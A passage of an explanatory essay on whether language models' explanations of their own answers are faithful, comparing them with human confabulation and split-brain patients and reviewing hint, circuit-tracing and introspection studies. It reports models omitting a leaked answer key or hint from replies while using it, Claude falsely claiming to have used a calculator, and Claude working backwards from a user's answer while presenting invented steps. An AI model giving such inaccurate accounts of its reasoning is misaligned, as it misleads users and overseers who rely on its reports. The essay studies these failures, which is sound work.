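OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case: 93 percent of its traces contained a keyword, but none of its 819 replies did. The type of hint also mattered. When models followed a professor's suggestion, they mentioned it in both the trace and the reply 58.8 percent of the time. When they followed what the prompt presented as an earlier answer, they mentioned it only in the trace 72.2 percent of the time.

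Young warns that keyword matching misses paraphrases. It can also produce false matches, since words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" may appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons, and a model that mentions the professor may be explaining why the professor is wrong. The 55.4 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of how often a model recognized that the hint had swayed it.

Even so, these omissions differ from the shoppers', who had, as far as anyone knows, no record of how position had affected their choices. When a model's trace includes discussion of a leaked answer key, that text is still in the model's context when it writes the reply. If the reply then justifies the answer without mentioning the key, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and the reply is closer to a partial account or to concealment than to confabulation. Young hypothesizes that this is a side effect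 of training rather than intentional deception. If rewards depend only on the answer, a model may learn to leave material that looks suspicious out of the reply while still using it in the trace.

### Weak cues and fading cues

One objection to all these studies is that a cue may be too minor to mention. Someone explaining why they took a job can reasonably leave out the pleasant weather on the day of the interview. Researchers try to avoid this problem by counting only cases in which the answer matched the one the cue suggested. Some cues are also plainly not minor, such as the expert's opinion in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, which the explanations still rarely credited.

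A cue that changes an answer may only break a near-tie. If a model is almost evenly split between B and C, a professor's remark can tip it toward C, even though most of the case for C came from the question itself. An explanation that gives only the arguments for C is then mostly true, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the model would have chosen C without the remark.

The objection is stronger where few answers matched the cue. In Young's companion study, when the hint was improperly obtained information, models chose the hinted wrong option in 3,239 cases, more than half of the nearly 6,000 runs with that type of hint. When the hint was a visual pattern, they did so in only 186 cases, about 3 percent. Young counts a case as influenced when the answer matched the hint and was wrong, but a model can make the same mistake without the hint. Ordinary errors could therefore account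 for many of the 186. The visual pattern was also the hint that models most often mentioned in neither text, in about 38 percent of cases. In some of those cases, models may have left it out because it hadn't affected their answer.

Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarizes, gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. One possible reason is that a helpful hint points to an answer the model can also justify by ordinary reasoning. If so, tests with misleading hints could underestimate how often models leave out an influence in everyday use, where much of the outside information they receive is correct.

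*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different concern, the "vanishing signal problem". Planted cues reveal unfaithful explanations only when they influence models' answers, and the paper argues that more capable models will inevitably stop being influenced by them. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable evaluations dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

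The open-weight models that Young tested still chose the hinted wrong answer in roughly 30 percent of the runs with hints. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, did so more often than DeepSeek-R1, which is about a year older. But the concern is sound in principle. As a model follows fewer hints, researchers have fewer explanations to check, and those that remain come from unusual questions on which the model was easily swayed. Even if a model ignored every planted hint, that wouldn't show that it explains itself faithfully. It might still give more weight to a candidate's gender than its explanations suggest, as GPT-3.5 did in Matton and colleagues' nursing example.

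### When someone names the true cause

Researchers can also tell the speaker what they think influenced the behavior. The shoppers denied that position had affected them, and another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson produced a more striking denial. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

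The students strongly denied that their overall liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of those traits, though their explanation was a plausible account of how people come to dislike someone.

Language models are much quicker to accept blame. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models matched three short exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, which many models attributed to an adult. When the researchers revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their original choices, the models almost never blamed the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking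 the user and 68 contained a form of the word "stereotype". Yet it had been the least accurate model and the most confident when it saw the answers without any added framing.

| Model | Accuracy without added framing | Mean stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
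| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The study concludes that how well a model diagnoses itself does not track how well it judges. DeepSeek V4 is a clear example, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often. The count also includes both models that admit to stereotyping and models that explain how they avoided a stereotype. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply what it had said to a later judgment.

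Researchers also asked people and models different questions. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a particular cause, whereas the models were told only the correct answer and had to identify the cause of their mistake themselves. For a closer comparison, researchers could tell a model that a hint had changed its answer and ask whether it agreed. Agreement alone would mean little, because a model that readily accepts criticism might also accept a false accusation. Researchers could test for this by also asking about cues that had no effect, like Maier's useless hint, and checking whether the model says it was influenced only by the cues that changed its answer.

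### Planting an influence on the report itself

A cue can also change what a speaker reports while the situation stays the same. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. With every action, the model also had to describe its current processing state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One available tool was described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the model to a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

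After the models used the reset tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. To find out which part of the reset tool mattered, Szeider kept its description but replaced the message it returned with a more neutral one. The average drop was about the same, at 1.29 points, so the description was enough to cause the drop.

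Szeider calls this a failure of semantic invariance, meaning that the report changed with what the surrounding words meant, even though the task stayed the same. But the models had to rate their processing state, not their progress, so a model that believes a tool has reset its processing has some reason to report less strain, even if it is no closer to finishing.

In a further condition, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to treat any talk of strain or resets as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Claude stopped using it altogether, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. For Gemini and Grok, at least, the ratings failed as a measure of progress even when Szeider told the models to rate only that.

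The experiment tested reports of a state, so it does not show that a model's reasons for a choice would shift in the same way. It also does not show whether the models' internal processing changed, because the ratings would look the same if the tool's description had changed only the words and numbers they produced. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill. A patient who takes one and reports less pain may be reporting a real change caused by the pill's description, and the models may likewise have accurately reported a change in their processing.

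## Described methods compared with the processes found inside

The experiments with stockings, word pairs and exam hints tested claims about what influenced an answer. Testing a claim about how the answer was produced, such as "I added the ones and carried the 1", requires evidence of what happened inside the person or model. The most striking evidence of this kind comes from patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres and, for language models, from tracing and altering activations.

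### Split-brain patients

Michael Gazzaniga began testing these patients in the 1960s, as a graduate student in Roger Sperry's laboratory. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes his method. What a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes to the left. Gazzaniga showed pictures on one side of a screen for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patient to look across and let the other hemisphere see them.

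In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. The patients could therefore name an object that appeared on the right but not one that appeared on the left, although they could point to it with their left hand.

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga studied a patient known as P.S., who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When the command "stand up" appeared on the left of the screen, he stood up. When the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." He routinely gave explanations like this, without any sign of surprise.

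In the best-known test, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to choose related pictures from a set, he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, which went with the snow, with his left. When asked about his choices, he said, according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken". He added that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that he could have said "I don't know".

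His answer fit what his left hemisphere could see, which was a chicken claw and his hand pointing at a shovel. The surgery had cut the route by which the snow scene would normally have reached the speaking hemisphere. This makes it much harder to argue, as critics could about the shoppers in the stocking study, that he knew more about his choice than the questions brought out. A person can evidently give a fluent reason, and seem to believe it, with no information about the cause.

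These results come from a handful of people, all with a history of severe epilepsy. LeDoux and colleagues leave open whether illness had reorganized some patients' brains and changed what the right hemisphere could do. But the lack of insight did recur. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, describes a patient called Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His spoken comments showed that he had no idea why he had drawn it.

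More recent work also suggests that split-brain patients' hemispheres are less separate than the early studies implied. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, these patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view. One patient, D.D.C., had to judge whether two shapes matched. His hemispheres seemed to work separately when he judged automatically, but together when he had to approach the task deliberately.

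This weakens the claim that the speaking hemisphere *could not* have known the cause. But it could have known that something flashed up on the left without knowing that it was a snow scene. Even if some information about the snow got across, the chicken coop was still not the reason the left hand chose the shovel.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older lightweight model from Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

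To find out what the model had actually done, the researchers used circuit tracing, which replaces the model with a more readable imitation. The imitation's parts are called features, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers run a prompt through the imitation and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then discard the weak contributions and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main routes from the question to the answer.

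Researchers normally guess a feature's label from examples of text that activate it. For addition, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly which sums it responded to.

The diagram for 36 + 59 shows two main paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

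Claude's explanation is partly right. It did combine the 6 with the 9, using what amounts to a memorized addition table for single digits, as many people do. But the schoolbook method adds the ones before the tens, because the tens digit depends on whether there is a 1 to carry. Claude estimated the size of the sum and found the last digit in parallel. The researchers also traced the conversation in which they had asked for the explanation, and found that the same features produced the 95 there.

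To check the diagram, the researchers altered the corresponding activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect on the two paths.

The main evidence against carrying is that the size path kept working when the ones were disrupted. If Claude had needed a carry from the ones before it could add the tens, disrupting the ones should have disrupted the tens as well. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself, but when they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, Claude answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would have given. Even if the 8 did come from 9 + 9, it would not rule out carrying,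 because 9 + 9 also produces a 1 to carry.

The last-digit features also appeared in text that contained no visible sum. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" helped Claude predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced them with features for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The path is therefore unlikely to be specific to one arithmetic prompt.

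### A square root, a cosine and a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three problems in which Claude wrote out its steps *before* answering. One required the square root of 0.64. In its written steps, Claude used the square root of 64, and the trace showed that the model had computed this root, so the written step was faithful.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot work out directly. Claude gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, which was false because it had none. The researchers found no sign of any other calculation in the trace, though their method may have missed one. For example, Claude might have made an informed guess, since the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

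In the third problem, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The trace showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and presenting the result as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 4, the 5 or the division, Claude became less likely to write 0.8.

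The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Claude's steps changed so that they led to whatever the user had suggested. In the square root problem, it kept arriving at 8, despite some second-guessing. Anyone with a chat window could run this test, without access to activations, to show that the hint had determined the answer. The trace also revealed the process, a division that appeared nowhere in Claude's text.

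The researchers designed these problems with a clear idea of what they would find. Auditing a model without knowing what to look for would be harder. They also could not explain why Claude used the hint, because their method does not trace what determines which earlier words the model draws on.

### Arithmetic in other models

Anthropic built both Claude and the tracing method, so independent evidence matters. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found a similar split. Some components mainly approximated the size of the sum, while others computed its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 (the remainder for 10 is the last digit). Disabling the patterns the study identified showed that they contributed to the answers.

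*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock. On a ten-hour clock, 36 sits at 6, and moving 9 hours forward leads to 5. Circuit tracing shows a lookup table for the same step, but in a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing method can "shatter" geometric structures into separate entries. How Claude finds the last digit is therefore uncertain, but neither account involves carrying.

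*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying what happens inside models, tried to locate a "carry the one" step by swapping activations between sums with and without a carry. The swaps seemed to work on sums where the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer, so they had probably changed the digit itself. On random sums, where the two were independent, the swaps failed completely.

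In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must determine the carry into a column before it has written any of the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues found that its activations track a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential.

In 123 + 392 + 136, for instance, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounding this down gives the correct carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some error and then rounds down. If so, its mistakes should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, and they did.

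Larger models also make mistakes when a column's sum is close to the point of carrying. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes carry a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fail to carry it when the column adds up to 10. These errors and misaligned digits together made up 88, 63 and 92 percent of the three models' addition mistakes, respectively. A model that estimates sizes would be expected to have particular trouble with 9 and 10, but the school rule gives no reason for it.

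It is less clear whether models use the carries in their activations. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, another open model. Dalton tried three ways of altering them, but none reliably changed the answer as a different carry should. One method produced the expected answer in 12.5 percent of 64 test pairs for the fully trained model, and another never did. The carry may be spread across the activations in a form these methods cannot change, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

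Successful interventions can also mislead. In his experiments with the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in one model's activations that encoded which option the expert had named. Altering this pattern had a large effect. But altering a pattern derived in the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of it was unrelated to the expert's choice.

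Dalton also studied Olmo when it wrote out its working. Blocking the fully trained model's access to its written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. A model may therefore use carries when it writes out its working but use another method when it answers in one word. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small model trained on multiplication with spaces between the digits does learn to represent carries explicitly. The paper suggests that large models have not learned this because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

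Even Claude's estimate of about 92 allows for the ten that a child would carry, so it is too strong to say that language models don't carry. But the trace does not support the sequence Claude described, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

### Objections to the addition case

Claude may have taken "How did you get that?" as a request for a method, much as a teacher who knows by heart that 36 + 59 is 95 might still tell a pupil to carry the 1. The published case is a single exchange with one wording of the question, so it can't show whether Claude tried to report its process and failed, or never tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies, but this exchange isn't enough to support that claim.

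The mismatch remains a problem despite the objection, because a user who takes the reply as a report will believe something false. In a better experiment, researchers would explicitly ask the model to describe the process it used, allow "I can't tell" as an answer, and include sums that the model solves by different internal processes. If the description stayed the same when the process changed, it would not be grounded in that process.

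It may also seem unfair to expect Claude to report how it adds when people can't say how they retrieve 3 + 4. Most adults would say they just know it. Claude answered in one word, without written working, so it was arguably closer to someone recalling 3 + 4 than to someone doing a long sum on paper. Someone working on paper can report the 15 and the carried 1 because these are intermediate results, which Nisbett and Wilson would have counted as content.

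So it would be unreasonable to fault Claude for not listing its features. But an adult asked about 3 + 4 does not normally claim to have counted up from 3. Claude could have said that the answer just came to it. Instead it named specific steps, as the patient did when he explained the shovel.

A more serious problem is that the tracing method is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that their published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced many of the findings on smaller models, but each diagram still covers only one prompt. Claude could have been carrying the 1 along some path the method missed, especially since almost every prompt the researchers studied involved several mechanisms at once.

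The evidence therefore doesn't rule out that Claude carried a digit. But changes made to Claude itself show that an estimate of the sum's size and a separate calculation of its last digit both contributed to the answer. Claude's explanation didn't mention the estimate, so even if Claude also carried, the explanation left out an important part of the process and falls short of Barez and colleagues' standard for a faithful explanation.

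In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) question the assumption that a model has one method to report. They argue that a model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and compare the model to a jury that works in shifts, leaves notes on a table and must return a single verdict. On this view, the ability to do something and the ability to explain it can exist without each other much more easily in a model than in a person. Claude's inaccurate explanation would then not be evidence that it is bad at addition.

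Despite the number of mechanisms, one sentence could have accurately summarized both main paths: "I estimated that the total was a little over 90 and worked out separately that it ended in 5." Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude described the method taught in school because models learn to explain by imitating explanations in their training data, but learn to add by a different process.

The comparison with split-brain patients is weakest on whether the explainer has access to what caused the behavior. Surgery had cut the main connection between the patient's speaking hemisphere and the hemisphere that saw the snow scene. Nobody has shown that anything similar separates Claude's explanation from the activations that produced the answer 95.

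## What a model can draw on when asked about an earlier answer

A language model asked about an earlier answer may be in a better position to explain itself than the split-brain patients were, depending on what information about that answer it can still access.

### From the question to the explanation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to recommend an Italian city for a weekend, and it answers "Bologna". The user then asks, "Why did you say that?" The software adds this question to the context and runs the model again.

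When the model processed the earlier words, each layer computed two lists of numbers for every word: a key and a value. The key helps determine which later words will draw on that word, and the value is the information they receive. The software usually stores both in a cache to avoid computing them again. As the model processes "Why did you say that?", each layer compares the new words with its stored keys and takes in an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. If the reply begins "Because of its food", the rest of the explanation has to fit those words.

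The explanation can draw on four sources. One of them is the model's weights, the internal settings that training adjusted.

| Source | What it might add to "Why Bologna?" | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | The user mentioned food markets | Anyone who reads the conversation |
| Cached keys and values | Traces of how the model processed the request | Only someone with access to the model's internals |
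| Dispositions in the weights | A tendency to recommend smaller cities | Observers can infer it from many answers |
| Human explanations learned in training | Reasons that travel writers give for visiting Bologna | Anyone who has read travel writing |

The human explanations a model learned in training play the role that causal theories play for people in Nisbett and Wilson's account. The model can produce a fluent reply from these explanations alone.

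A model's dispositions can also shape what it says about itself without it looking back at a particular answer. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. Such a reply can be right about a tendency without explaining what caused a particular answer.

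### What the model can no longer use

Some of what the model computed for the first answer is no longer available when the user asks about it. Later words can use a layer's results only through the keys and values of the layer above. The last layer has no layer above it, so its output for an earlier word was used only to compute the probabilities for the next word. If the model gave Bologna a probability of 40 percent and Verona 35 percent, the cached keys and values contain no direct record of those figures. They do contain results from the layers just below the last, but only the last few layers can use them, which leaves little processing to turn them into an explanation.

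The random draw that selected "Bologna" over "Verona" is also lost. The software made that draw outside the model, and the only trace of it is the word "Bologna".

If the model wrote a reasoning trace before answering, the trace may be missing too. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard these traces between turns. A model hosting a game of Hangman may pick a secret word in its trace, but the word is gone by the player's next guess, so the model has to make up a new one. The paper documents this failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

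Discarding the trace also changes what the model can recover from the remaining words. A word's activations depend on the text before it, so if the software processes "Bologna" again without the trace, the keys and values for that word will differ.

When a different model takes over, for instance because the user switches to a cheaper one, the first model's internal state is lost. The new model can't use the first model's cached keys and values because its weights are different, so the software runs it on the text from the beginning. Its activations reflect how it reads the recommendation, not how the first model arrived at it. It may still write "I chose Bologna because…", and the user may see no difference.

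### Sarkar's argument and the cache

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this kind of loss is total. He writes that explaining an earlier output is "simply another execution of the language model". The model predicts text that will satisfy the request and does not examine the computation behind the earlier output. If the second run has no access to information about that computation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain. He thinks the same is true when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

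Sarkar's argument works only if its condition holds, and the obvious reply is the cache. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, quote a version of this reply that draws on the pseudonymous writer Janus. Information can move up through the layers and across to later words in any order, so an earlier activation can influence a later one by many routes. There are 184,756 routes up 10 layers and across 10 words, moving one step at a time. Sarkar's condition therefore holds for the last layer's output and for discarded traces, but not for most of what the model computed while answering.

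The objection that a model explains its answer in "another execution" is also weaker than it sounds, because the second run either reuses the internal states of the first or reproduces them. The same model processing the same text produces the same activations. A model also runs again for every word it writes. If a new run could not draw on earlier ones, the end of a sentence could not depend on how the model had processed the beginning.

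Sarkar also sets a high bar for a true explanation, which would refer to something like the training data, the model's parameters or the activations involved. He accepts that people's explanations of their own behavior rarely mention neurons. "I went along with the professor's suggestion" could be a faithful explanation by Barez and colleagues' standard, even though it doesn't mention activations.

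But the cache reply only shows what the architecture permits. It doesn't show that any of the routes, however many there are, carries the cause of an answer into the explanation. A model also seems able to report only some of what is in its activations. Anthropic researchers found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the representations a model can report are a subset, located in a band of intermediate layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss this finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Experiments are needed to determine whether models use their earlier internal states when they describe themselves.

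### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey ran his concept-injection test on several Claude models. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get the pattern to inject. In the test prompt, he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one.

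At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Opus 4 did about as well. To count as a success, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never reported one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, but that is far below 20 percent.

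To check whether the injected patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. He also tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, so it didn't have to claim a detection to mention the injected one. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections.

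The ability is narrow, however. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection. Correct reports also included details with no support in the experiment. After Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness or shouting, but it also called the thought "overly intense". One reply can therefore contain both a grounded report and a confabulation, and the reader cannot tell them apart.

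Lindsey kept the injection going while the model replied, so the result is about a state the model was still in. But a user who asks "Why did you say that?" is asking about an earlier state. Lindsey tested recall of an earlier state in a separate experiment with prefilled answers, described in the next section.

### Noticing a concept after its removal

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, only while the software built the cache for an opening exchange. They then switched off the injection, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The text of the opening exchange was the same whether or not they injected anything, so only the cache could carry any information about the injection.

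With no further help, the model almost always denied that there had been an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how the cache carries information forward and summarized Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

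The model's activations contained information about an injected concept even when the model answered "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layer 60, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. At layer 62, they could also often tell which of nine concepts they had injected. With the most favorable prompt, the model chose correctly from a list 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

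A good briefing does not always make models more accurate. The highest accuracy, 84 percent where guessing would give 50, came from combining meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Injections also shifted the Qwen model's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. That is less than the 39-point shift on the question about injection, but it suggests that part of the effect comes from general uncertainty.

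### What the models are detecting

A model that reports an injection may have detected that someone altered its activations, or only that something is odd. In Lindsey's design, the alteration and the oddness always occurred together. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated them by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the Qwen model did about as well when they falsely told it that they had altered its weights as when they told it the truth.

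Models can also detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it reliably, as Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in large open models. In those cases, the models tended to name common, concrete things such as "apple". This looks like classic confabulation. The model correctly detects that something happened and fills in the rest with whatever comes most easily.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. One set of features supports the answer "No" by default. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the first set and so make "Yes" possible. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which helps explain why a model can do one without the other.

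Training affects both what a model can detect and what it reports. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8 percent of injections at a moderate strength. When Macar and colleagues disabled the activation pattern behind its refusals, detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent. A model's report that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that it has no information to report.

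None of these studies asked a model why it had given an answer. Lindsey suggests that the most mundane explanation of his results is that separate circuits each support one narrow ability. If so, a model that can notice a stray concept may still be unable to tell whether a professor's hint changed its answer.

### Confidence stored with the answer

Injected concepts are artificial, but models also draw on stored states in a more ordinary task, when users ask how sure they are of an answer. A model could work out its confidence from the question and answer when asked, or it could have evaluated the answer earlier and look up the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions.

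In their prompts, a line break followed the model's answer, and the request for a confidence rating came later. A model cannot look ahead, so its activations at the line break could not depend on that request. Yet when the researchers added a pattern for high or low confidence there, the rating rose or fell. They also replaced the activations at the line break after a confident answer with those from an unconfident answer to another question. The model then reported less confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed.

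Kumaran and colleagues then blocked some of the routes through the cache. When they stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer at the moment of rating, its ratings changed no more than when they blocked an irrelevant position. When they stopped it from looking back at the line break, about 21 percent of the ratings changed. This effect appeared only with a short prompt, probably because longer prompts gave the information other routes. The results suggest that the model evaluates its answer just after completing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The researchers regard this as the main route to a rating, but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

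This is good evidence against the claim that everything a model says about an earlier answer is invented afterwards. But the stored evaluation is not a record of how the model reached the answer. Altering the activations just before the answer, which produced its first word, had no effect on the rating. Measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38 percent for the activations at the line break. The process seems similar to a student finishing an answer, looking it over and thinking it seems right. The student can report that impression accurately and still be wrong about how they reached the answer.

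### A secret choice that nobody made

In the cases so far, the model had a state to report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what happens when it has none. He showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them: "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." After the reply "DONE", he asked a few yes-or-no questions and then asked which option the model had chosen.

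Every run had the same text up to the final question, and the same text produces the same internal state. If the model had picked an option at the start, it would have been the same option in every run. Instead, the answers were spread across the ten options, so an answer of "3" in one run and "7" in another could not both have been earlier choices. The runs first differed when the software picked a word for the final answer.

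Shkolnikov compared this with a version in which the instructions included the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave about 99.9 percent of the probability to option 8, so they could stick to a secret choice when the context contained one. In a third version, software picked an option at random from the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. When he asked again, the models' preferred answer matched that option in about 99 percent of cases.

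The models likewise explained whichever choice was already in the text. When Shkolnikov supplied both the choice of 8 and a reason for it, that it was an even-numbered option, they repeated that reason. So the models could report a reason that existed, but they also made up reasons when none had existed. His question encouraged them to make up reasons, because it required a sentence beginning "I chose index N because" and gave them no opportunity to say that they had not chosen anything.

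The cache can preserve a great deal about how a model processed a text, but it cannot hold a choice that the text leaves open, because the text determines everything in the cache. Baldelli and colleagues prove a related point about Hangman. When the board shows "_AT" and the player guesses C, the host must say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "bat". A model that has only the public conversation is in the same state either way, so it can't give the right reply in both cases. It could avoid this problem by always choosing the same word after the same opening, but Shkolnikov's models did not do so.

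A person who thinks of a number between 1 and 10 normally has it in mind before anyone asks, and can report it. A model can do something comparable by writing its choice in a reasoning trace, but only while the software keeps the trace in the context.

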